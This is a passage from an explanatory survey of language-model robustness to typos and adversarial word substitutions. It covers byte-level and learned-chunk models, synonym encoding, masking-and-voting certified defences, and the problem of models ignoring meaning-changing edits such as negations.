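TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens learned only from English text and doesn't read bytes. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster uses the same one for both. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness. If so, giving a word the same tokens wherever it appears may matter more than using very small tokens. But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean input of the fourteen tokenizers, so its small drops in accuracy need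 the same caution as ByT5's.

### Does a larger model close the gap?

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama-3.2 version at three sizes. Its average drop was 0.26 with both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 with seven billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size.

The average drop changed little with model size because it includes changes to the text that larger models handle no better, such as decorative Unicode characters. Larger models did handle noise better. From the smallest model to the largest, the drop on English noise shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 and then 0.09, and the drop on noise in other languages shrank from 0.26 to 0.14. The seven-billion-parameter model with an ordinary tokenizer was more robust to English noise than the one-billion-parameter model that read bytes.

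### Why single bytes are expensive

ByT5's tokenizer produces 4.4 units per English word, while the other thirteen tokenizers produce between 1.1 and 1.8. It produces 7.7 per Farsi word. The network has to process every unit, so the same text takes several times as much computation.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to make a byte-reading model smaller or train it on less text. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compared models that used the same amount of computation and text. The model that read ordinary tokens had 760 million parameters, while the byte-reading model had only 210 million and was much worse at predicting text.

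In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) investigated what byte-level models lack by giving models with 1.7 billion parameters one advantage of ordinary tokens at a time. In one experiment, they packed four bytes into each position for the first 50,000 training steps, so the model read four times as much text for the same computation. After they switched it to single bytes, it soon overtook a model that had read single bytes throughout.

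Marking where each ordinary token begins also helped, even when the marks were present only during training. Adding about 70 million embedding parameters to imitate a larger vocabulary helped only a little. Gigant and colleagues did not measure robustness, but their results suggest that tokens help mainly by compressing text and showing where meaningful units begin. A byte-level model could get both benefits by learning to group bytes.

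### How a model can form its own chunks

Hwang and colleagues built such a model, called H-Net. It processes text in four steps.

1. **Encoder.** A small network reads the bytes from left to right and produces a vector at each one. The vector reflects that byte and the bytes before it.
2. **Boundary prediction.** The model compares neighbouring vectors and starts a new chunk where they differ enough. It keeps the vector at the start of each chunk and drops the others.
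3. **Core transformer.** A much larger network processes the remaining vectors, as an ordinary language model processes tokens. It contains most of the parameters.
4. **Decoder.** The model copies each chunk's result back to the positions of its bytes, adds the fine detail from the encoder, and uses another small network to predict the next byte.

For the boundary decision, H-Net computes two vectors from the encoder's output at each position t, written qₜ and kₜ. The boundary score is

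pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)),

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A new chunk begins if pₜ is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.6 gives a score of 0.2 and no boundary, while a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7 and a boundary.

Uncertain boundaries have less effect than certain ones. Before copying the results back to the bytes, H-Net blends each chunk's result ẑ with the blended result z̄ of the chunk before it:

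z̄ₜ = Pₜ ẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ) z̄ₜ₋₁.

Here t counts chunks and Pₜ is the boundary score at the start of chunk t. With a score of 1, the model uses only the new chunk's result, and with a score of 0.5, it uses half of that and half of the result carried over from earlier chunks. This blending also lets the boundary predictor be trained together with the rest of the model, since a small change in a score makes a small change in the output.

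H-Net learns to divide text into chunks without being given word boundaries. An extra term in the loss only penalizes making too many or too few chunks. In an H-Net matched to the ordinary model with 760 million parameters, chunks averaged 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokenizer. H-Net performed as well as the ordinary model with the same computation. A version that groups its chunks into larger chunks predicted text better than the ordinary model after 30 billion bytes of training.

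*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters to decide where chunks begin. This model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new chunk starts where that uncertainty is high or rises sharply. For example, the first letter of a name is hard to predict, but the rest of a familiar name is easy and can form one chunk. The resulting model, BLT, averaged 61.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary model trained with the same computation, both with eight billion parameters. Longer chunks can save nearly half the computation when the model is in use, but a version with six-byte chunks averaged 58.0%.

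### Can learned boundaries bring the fragility back?

Both designs spread a typo's effect over more of the text. In H-Net, a wrong byte changes the encoder's vectors from that point on, which can move the chunk boundaries there and later. In BLT, a misspelling probably makes the next letters harder to predict, which could split the word into more chunks. BLT also adds information about sequences of three to eight bytes to each byte's embedding, so one wrong byte can alter the embeddings at eight positions. The core transformer might then receive unfamiliar pieces of a word, much as an ordinary model does. The extra chunks could also help, because BLT would apply more computation to the misspelled word.

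BLT still did well in Pagnoni and colleagues' own noise test despite these possible effects. They altered HellaSwag in five ways. In this benchmark, a model picks the most sensible of four continuations. The table gives accuracy in percent for BLT and two ordinary models with eight billion parameters.

| Change to the text | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | BLT, same amount of text | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
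|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Spaces between letters | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Characters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Reported average with noise | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

(BLT's five scores actually average 65.1.) With equal training data, BLT was more accurate under every kind of noise. But an ordinary model trained on sixteen times as much data did about equally well, so more training can apparently substitute for reading bytes when the input is noisy. It doesn't do so for tasks that involve spelling. BLT correctly spelled out 99.9% of the words in a spelling test, while Llama 3 spelled out 1.1%, and Llama 3.1 remained poor at most tasks that involve letters. The ability to spell words seems to be separate from the ability to handle misspelled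 ones.

Hwang and colleagues likewise report that H-Net, without training on noisy text, was far more robust on these noisy versions of HellaSwag than an ordinary model. But the five changes don't closely resemble human typing. Three of them change capitalization or add spaces between letters, which breaks up ordinary tokens far more than most typos do.

Altıntaş and colleagues found less of an advantage on their own questions. A BLT model with one billion parameters had a drop of 0.06 on English noise, compared with 0.08 for Meta's Llama-3.2 model of the same size. On noise in other languages, BLT did worse, at 0.23 against 0.18. They also tested Bolmo, a family of byte-level models converted from ordinary OLMo models. The smaller Bolmo had a drop of 0.23 on English noise, larger than any of the fourteen models in the main experiment had, and the larger one had a drop of 0.11. Training differed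 between these models in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of chunking. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned chunks are "a learned form of tokenization" and may inherit its weaknesses.

### Converting an ordinary model

Converting a token-trained model into a byte-level one allows a closer look at the boundaries and takes much less compute than training a byte-level model from scratch. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B into H-Nets using 125 billion bytes of text.

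They first trained a byte encoder to produce, at the last byte of each token, a vector close to the original model's embedding of that token. They then trained the encoder and core transformer to match the original model's predictions, and trained the boundary predictor to copy the original tokenizer's boundaries. The model now read bytes but still wrote tokens, so in a second stage they replaced its output layer to make it write bytes as well.

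Conversion reduced accuracy somewhat. Across eight benchmarks, the model based on Llama lost an average of 1.3 percentage points after the first stage and 2.9 after the second, while the one based on Qwen lost 1.7 and 2.2. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, the finished Llama model scored 51.8% instead of 56.0%, and the finished Qwen model scored 68.5% instead of 73.0%.

It also failed to make the models more robust. Bao and colleagues measured how much of a model's margin over guessing survives noise:

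robustness score = 100 × (noisy accuracy − 25%) / (clean accuracy − 25%).

On noisy HellaSwag, Llama's score fell from 59.7 to 59.1 after the first stage and 55.4 after the second. Qwen's fell from 68.3 to 65.8 and then 53.4. Reading bytes evidently isn't enough to make a model robust, at least when training, as here, recreates the original embeddings and token boundaries, which in effect makes the model depend on particular tokens again.

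Bao and colleagues found that the model nearly always ended a chunk just before a space. Extra spaces between letters therefore made it cut the text into single letters, and missing spaces removed the signal it used to place boundaries. H-Net's original boundaries come from a different kind of training, so they may not have the same weakness.

Two attempted repairs helped little. Training on text without spaces raised the score only from 59.1 to 59.4. Penalizing boundaries at spaces reduced the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but mainly because clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58.5%. Noisy accuracy also fell, from 53.3% to 44.1%.

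Misplaced boundaries can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even on clean text. When Bao and colleagues replaced the boundary predictor with a separate small network that didn't share the encoder's vectors, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 69.5% to 39.1%.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tried computing byte-level probabilities from an ordinary model without retraining it. For their model with Gemma-2's tokenizer, the average relative drop in accuracy shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, but clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share retained suggests that accuracy on altered questions fell from roughly 64% to 54%. The method also took several hours for 40 questions that normally take a few minutes.

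### Training both kinds of model on noise

Does it still matter whether a model reads bytes if a developer can train it on noisy text? Bao and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.2-3B for ten passes over a noisy HellaSwag training set. The version that writes bytes had completed only the first part of the second stage, in which only the new output parts are trained.

| Model | Noisy accuracy before | Score before | Clean accuracy after | Noisy accuracy after | Score after |
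|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes tokens | 54.1% | 59.7 | 71.9% | 57.2% | 68.7 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 53.3% | 59.1 | 73.6% | 59.0% | 69.9 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 47.5% | 48.5 | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.0 |

Training on noise raised every model's score by at least nine points and left the three within about one point of each other, so it mattered much more than the choice between bytes and tokens. The ordinary model's score rose partly because its clean accuracy fell, but its noisy accuracy also rose by three points. All three models trained on the kinds of noise used in the test, so their gains on unfamiliar noise could be smaller.

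Bao and colleagues emphasize that the model that reads bytes and writes tokens scored higher than the ordinary model. Nearly all of its lead comes from text with spaces between the letters, on which it rose from 48.8% to 56.1% while the ordinary model stayed at 46.6%. Ordinary tokens seem to set a limit there that fine-tuning couldn't overcome. On the other four kinds of noise, the ordinary model averaged 59.9% and the byte-reading one 59.7%. The ordinary model was better with dropped characters, random capitals and repeated characters, and worse only with text in all capitals.

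### Noise and deliberate attacks

These experiments all test models on noisy input. Altıntaş and colleagues used changes that people make naturally, and the HellaSwag tests applied fixed kinds of alteration. None of the experiments involved searching for the version of each question that would hurt performance most, so their results can't show how byte-level models perform in the worst case.

Reading bytes rules out attacks that change only the tokenization, like the one Steger and colleagues used, but an attacker can still change letters or substitute words. Models that form their own chunks may give the attacker another target, because a well-placed space or wrong letter could move a chunk boundary as well as misspell a word.

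## Does it help to merge similar words or hide some of them?

Changing the tokenizer does little to help a model with synonyms such as "young" and "youthful". To have the model treat the two alike, a developer can give them one shared code before the model reads the text. The developer can also hide some of the words, so that the model learns not to rely on any particular one. Researchers developed both ideas mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, encoders from 2018 and 2019 that they fine-tuned to sort texts into a few categories. The accuracy figures are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the reasoning behind the methods doesn't depend on those models, and some recent work extends it to large language models.

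### How one synonym can change the answer

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a BERT classifier that correctly labelled "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as favourable, but labelled it unfavourable when "untouched" replaced "intact". A spellchecker can't catch such a change because every word is spelled correctly.

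Attack programs search for synonyms that have this effect. They typically find the words that most affect the classifier's confidence, try several replacements for each, and keep those that lower its confidence in the right answer. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, two such programs cut RoBERTa's accuracy on long film reviews from 91.5% to 0.5% and 0%.

Part of the weakness probably comes from shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on its training data but not elsewhere. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier meant to recognize texts about the company Apple. If nearly all its training examples contain the word "Apple", it can learn to look for that word and ignore the rest. It will then wrongly accept "I ate an apple this morning", and it may miss a report that quotes Tim Cook without naming the company. Relying on so few words also makes it obvious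 which words an attacker should change.

### Giving many spellings one code

Jones and colleagues built an encoder that replaces every word with a code before the classifier reads it. If "aunt" and all its likely misspellings have the same code, those misspellings can't affect the classifier. But different words can share a misspelling. Dropping a letter from "aunt" gives "aut", and so does adding one to "at". Unless "at" and "aunt" have the same code, this typo will change the code of one of them.

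Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims stability and fidelity. An encoder is stable if typos rarely change a word's code, and faithful if the codes still distinguish the words that matter. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless. They score stability as

Stab = − Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

where ρ(w) is how often the word w occurs and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. Fidelity falls when words share a code, and it falls most when both are common. For two words with frequencies a and b, their formula gives a loss of 2ab / (a + b). Merging two words that each make up 1% of all text costs 0.01, while merging one of them with a word a hundred times rarer costs only 0.0002.

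The encoder starts with each of 100,000 common words in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves a weighted sum of the scores, γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability, and stops when no merger helps. Each group's code is its most common word, so BERT's input is still English words, and a developer can fine-tune it on encoded text in the usual way. A misspelling that could come from several words gets the code of the most common of those words. The same encoder works for any number of tasks.

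Encoding also lets the researchers calculate robust accuracy exactly, whereas most studies can only bound it. They allowed one typo in every word, leaving the first and last letters unchanged. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, and the average sentence in their film-review test has about 10⁹⁷. But most of these versions share the same few encodings. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all the versions had a single encoding, and nearly every sentence had few enough encodings that Jones and colleagues could run the classifier on all of them. They counted the rare sentences with more than 10,000 encodings as failures.

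The table gives averages over six tasks, which include judging reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a search attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Typo corrector followed by BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Encoding for stability alone (γ = 0) | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
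| Encoding that balances both (γ = 0.3) | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced encoding beat the typo corrector by 36 points in robust accuracy, and the true gap is probably larger because the corrector's 35.3% is an upper bound. Its clean accuracy was two points below the corrector's and ten below BERT's, though the loss varied a good deal between tasks. On film reviews, clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, and robust accuracy was 80.7%. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, clean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 59.2%, and robust accuracy was 49.8%, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

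The method did better when the attacker could only scramble each word's inner letters. BERT's average accuracy fell to 15.7% under this attack, while a stability-only encoding built for scrambled words had a robust accuracy of 81.4%. That fits Sperduti and Moreo's finding that scrambling makes very few English words indistinguishable, so the encoder has little to merge.

The guarantee doesn't cover a wrong first letter or a missing space. The encoder also treats each word separately, so it can't use the rest of the sentence to work out whether "aut" means "at" or "aunt".

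### Giving synonyms one code

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, applied the same idea to meaning. They used word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart. Their program goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The word takes the code of the nearest neighbour that already has one, or becomes a new code if none does. It then passes its code on to any neighbours still without one. Rare words therefore tend to get the code of a common synonym.

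The table shows BERT's accuracy on three tasks. "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy under three synonym-substitution programs.

| Task | Ordinary BERT, clean | Ordinary BERT, worst attack | Encoded, clean | Encoded, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.3% | 24.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| News topics | 94.6% | 58.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| Topics of online questions | 77.7% | 15.7% | 76.2% | 66.4% |

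On film reviews, encoding made the attacks almost entirely ineffective and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. But Wang and colleagues built all the synonym sets in their experiments from the same word vectors, so the encoder had already merged most of the words that the attacks would swap. Zeng and colleagues' objection to certified defences that depend on a known list of synonyms applies here too. A real attacker can use another list, ask a language model for replacements, or misspell a word.

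Making the groups larger doesn't solve this, because protection was greatest at a distance of 0.5 and declined beyond it, as the groups took in words that weren't synonyms. Any division into groups will also separate some similar words, since "good" may be close to "decent" and "decent" to "adequate" without "good" being close to "adequate". Which similar words are separated depends partly on the order in which the program assigns codes. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary instead of starting with the most common words, the encoding protected the classifiers much less.

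### Hiding keywords during training

Merging words changes what the model reads. Moon and colleagues left the input alone and tried to train the model out of its shortcuts. They first trained a classifier normally and picked out the words that received most of its attention, ten for each category. They then trained a classifier with two extra tasks:

- A program hides each keyword with probability 0.5, and the model has to guess the missing words from the rest of the text.
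- The program hides 90% of the other words, leaving mostly keywords, and the training pushes the model to give every category the same probability.

The first task teaches the model to use context, and the second discourages it from being confident without it. Both have small weights in the total loss (0.001 for the first and 0.001 or 0.0001 for the second), so ordinary classification still dominates.

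The extra tasks helped most when a classifier moved from one kind of text to another. BERT fine-tuned on food reviews classified 67.6% of film-review sentences correctly after ordinary training and 80.0% with the extra tasks. Its accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5%. On long film reviews, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 85.6%. On the four other pairs of review collections, it rose by only 0.7 to 2.7 points.

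Hiding random words achieved most of the largest gain seen with keywords. When Moon and colleagues hid random words and used one extra task at a time, accuracy on the film-review sentences still rose to 78.8% or 79.5%, depending on the task. Keywords had a clearer advantage, of one to three points, when the classifier had to recognize that a product review belonged to none of the categories it knew.

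Moon and colleagues found support for the view that a model handles unfamiliar text better when it depends less on a few words. They did not test typos or attacks, however, and an attacker looks for any words the model still depends on.

### Hiding random words and taking a vote

Zeng and colleagues hide words when the classifier is in use as well as during training. Their method, RanMASK, has three steps:

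1. **Training.** The classifier learns from texts in which a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, are masked.
2. **Copying.** For each new text, a program makes many copies and masks a different random selection of words in each.
3. **Voting.** The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins.

Suppose someone has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie" to mislead the classifier. In Zeng and colleagues' illustration, five copies of the changed sentence each keep three words. One copy shows only "I", "like" and "movie", which hides both changes. The classifier labels three copies "positive", one "negative" and one "neutral", so the final answer is "positive".

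Voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses replacements. Let a text have n words, of which each copy keeps k, and let the attacker replace d words. If a copy hides all the replaced words, it is identical to the matching copy of the original text, so its vote can't change. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With 50 words, 5 kept and 2 replaced, this is 1 − (45 × 44) / (50 × 49), or about 0.19. In the worst case, all of these copies used to vote for the right answer and now vote for the same wrong one. The right answer loses 19 percentage points, so it is certain to keep its majority if it started with more than 69% of the votes.

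The required share rises quickly with the number of replaced words. The middle column applies this worst-case argument to a 50-word text with 5 words kept. The last column uses an approximation that Zeng and colleagues adopt.

| Words replaced | Share of votes needed, worst case | Share needed, with the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 69% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 69% |
| 4 | 85% | 77% |
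| 5 | 92% | 87% |
| 6 | 99% | 98% |
| 7 | impossible | impossible |

An attack can only take away votes that the right answer already had, so that answer loses at most βΔ, where β is the share of the affected copies that voted for it. But β depends on which words the attacker replaces. Zeng and colleagues estimated β for randomly chosen positions, found it was close to the right answer's overall vote share, and used that share as an approximation.

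An attacker would not choose positions at random. If a review's verdict depends on the word "love", copies that show "love" will be classified correctly more often than the rest, so β will be higher than the estimate. The last column is then too optimistic, and only the worst-case figures are fully reliable.

Masking more words makes Δ smaller but leaves the classifier fewer words to use, and the best masking rate depends on the task. On AG News, short news reports on four topics, masking 90% of the words instead of 40% lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%, but more than half of the reports then had a guarantee against any five replaced words, instead of one. On SST-2, sentences from film reviews, the best guarantee covered two replaced words, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. With 90% of the words masked, the SST-2 classifier did no better than guessing, because a short sentence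 may contain only one or two words that express an opinion, and most masked copies hid them.

These guarantees use the approximation, and they hold with 95% confidence because Zeng and colleagues estimated each vote share from 5,000 masked copies. They also cover every possible replacement, including ones that reverse a sentence's meaning and should therefore change the classifier's answer.

### How much of the protection is real?

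Under actual attacks, part of the apparent benefit comes from the voting itself. Attack programs find replacements that slightly lower the classifier's confidence, then add more. When the classifier reports only a count of votes, a slightly harmful replacement may leave that count unchanged, so the program cannot detect its effect. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested a version that averages the classifier's raw scores over the copies, and recommend it for judging whether a defence works.

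The table gives accuracy on AG News under three attack programs. The first two replace words, and the third misspells them.

| Classifier | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| 90% masked, average of scores | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
| 90% masked, vote | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

With averaged scores, masking helps a lot against TextFooler but barely helps against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements. The effect of voting is even clearer when the program masks only 5% of the words, which guarantees almost nothing. In a separate comparison using BERT, voting still gave 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler, while averaging gave 13.2%. An attacker who changes several words at once, or who doesn't rely on confidence scores, could probably remove much of voting's advantage.

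Masking can also reduce reliance on irrelevant words. On long film reviews, RoBERTa's clean accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.0% with 30% of the words masked. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier had learned to rely on words with little connection to the reviewer's verdict, and that masking made this harder.

### Insertions and deletions

RanMASK's guarantee covers replaced words only. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out that inserting a single word is enough to void it, since the guarantee compares two texts of the same length, position by position. Their method deletes random words instead of masking them, so two texts of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter one. If each word disappears with probability p, all r edited words disappear with probability pʳ. The answer is safe as long as

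1 − pʳ ≤ (lead of the top answer over the runner-up) / 2.

If nine words in ten are deleted and the lead is 90 percentage points, this allows five edits, because 1 − 0.9⁵ is 0.41, which is less than half the lead (0.45). Six edits would give 0.47, which is more than half.

On AG News, masking did better than deletion at the 90% rate, with a median guarantee of four words, compared with three edits for deletion. Zeng and colleagues had reported five words for the same setting. Deletion did better on four collections of longer texts and ran about three times as fast. It worked especially well for spam detection, where accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% and the median email had a guarantee against any six edits, presumably because the signs of spam are spread over the whole message. In the same study, accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.3% for a guarantee against two edits.

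Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore delete a larger share of the words in longer texts. Across four tasks, this raised the average number of edits the model was guaranteed to withstand by more than 50%, with accuracy on clean text at most two points below that of the earlier methods. They still used RoBERTa, and they note that counting edits is only a stand-in for preserving meaning. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to search engines, where someone may alter a document to raise its ranking.

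### Adapting the vote to large language models

Large language models also make mistakes when a single word is replaced with a synonym. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". A model is likely to read this as praise, but may change its verdict if the word is "polite". Masking suits these models less than it suits BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining. A prompt with many masked words is ungrammatical and may have lost its meaning.

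One remedy is to fill the gaps before the vote. *MaskPure* (2024) does this for text classifiers, but on AG News its guarantees covered no more words than RanMASK's at the same masking rates. CluCERT, which fills the gaps with synonyms, first has a language model keep only the most informative words of the input. It then makes many copies, replacing some of these words at random with synonyms from a dictionary and from word vectors. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps the largest group, and takes a vote on the model's answers to the copies in it.

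The certificate requires the top answer to lead every other answer by more than 2γΔ, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the synonyms restore the meaning. In experiments that included classification and maths problems, CluCERT gave larger guarantees than earlier certified methods with less computation.

These guarantees are harder to interpret than RanMASK's. They apply to the shortened input, so they don't obviously cover an attacker who influences which words the language model discards. Synonyms also hide less than masks do. A mask looks the same whether it covers "polite" or "thoughtful", but a synonym chosen to resemble one may differ from a synonym chosen to resemble the other. The two copies may therefore differ even when the program has replaced the word that the attacker changed. The certificate then depends on γ, which is harder to establish than a count of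 hidden words.

Any voting method also needs answers that a program can count, such as sentiment labels or the results of maths problems. A chatbot's answers to an open question may all be worded differently, so a program would first have to decide which of them agree.

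## Can a model become too insensitive to words?

Changing one letter turns "The drug is not safe for children" into "The drug is now safe for children". A model that gives the same advice for both is dangerously wrong about one of them, but a test that only counts how often small edits change a model's answer would score this as a success. The guarantees that come from hiding words have the same problem, since they also cover replacements that reverse the meaning. Ignoring changes that should affect the answer is called excessive invariance, and it is the main objection to reducing lexical reliance. An attacker can exploit it by changing what a text means without changing the model's answer.

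### Small edits and large changes of meaning

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) made this argument for image classifiers. A defence usually aims to keep the model's answer the same for every input within some fixed distance of the original. This is safe only if inputs with the same correct answer always lie closer together than inputs with different correct answers.

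Counting word edits fails this test. "This medicine is unsafe for kids" is five word edits away from our sentence and means nearly the same, while the version with "now" is one edit away and means the opposite. A defence has to cover five edits to protect the paraphrase, but covering even one makes the model treat "now" as "not".

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure without this fault is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

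The researchers tested the argument on images of handwritten digits. One existing defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test images as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another. The defended model agreed with human labels on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, even when people no longer saw the original digit.

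When edits of up to 0.4 led people to relabel an image, an undefended model agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while five defended models agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Even models trained to resist changes of only up to 0.2 did worse than undefended ones when edits of 0.3 or more changed the correct label.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in language. They call a model fickle if its answer changes when it shouldn't and obstinate if its answer stays the same when it should change. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions are duplicates.

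To make the models less fickle, they trained them with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training. They then ran a synonym attack, which could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's answer changed. They also ran an antonym attack, which could replace one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. In one example, the antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", and BERT was still 97.6% confident that the question duplicated one about the difference.

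The table gives results for BERT. A2T trains the model on synonym replacements chosen to mislead it, and "balanced" is the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

| Training | Inference: accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds | Duplicates: accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
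| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful, but it raised the success rate of antonym attacks by five or six points, and by 11 points with RoBERTa on the inference task. Clean accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and synonym attacks would have missed the increase.

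However, the trade-off isn't inevitable. A2T gave BERT some protection against synonym swaps without making it more obstinate, although Chen and colleagues say it has the same weakness. When they added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found a trade-off on the duplicates task but no significant one on inference. The antonym figures are also too high in absolute terms, because swapping in an antonym sometimes leaves the right answer unchanged.

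Balanced training shows the model both kinds of change. For each text x, it makes a version s with synonyms and a version a with an antonym, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ · max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero once the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. Balanced training cut the success of antonym attacks by 40% on inference and by nearly two-thirds on duplicates, but lost more than half of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Its training antonyms also came from the same source as the attack's, so attacks that change the meaning in other ways could still succeed.

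### Do current models ignore changes of meaning?

Even without any training for robustness, models often give the same answer after an added word changes the meaning of a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer as before in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across eight models, the range was 37% to 71%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

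This kind of mistake matters more when the negation is a prohibition. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 50 programming problems. They swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", and ran the resulting programs on the original problem's tests. A program that followed the new wording should fail those tests, but only 54% of the programs failed. The models probably adapted even less often than that, because some programs fail through ordinary bugs. When the researchers instead deleted 90% of the problem description, the models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time.

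Part of this is due to the function's name, which came from the original problem and so contradicted the description after the swap. With a neutral name, the share of programs that failed the old tests rose from 54% to 66%.

Well-known riddles have a similar effect. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 84.9% of the time on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people were right 50.5% of the time on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The models did not use extended reasoning, and using it might have helped. But *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple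 Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution to a simplified version about a fifth of the time.

Perhaps the models treat the changed word as a typo and correct it. To test this, *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gave models school problems with subtly altered conditions and told them that the problems contained no mistakes and should be answered exactly as written. This helped somewhat, but most of the drop in scores remained, and scores on the original problems generally fell.

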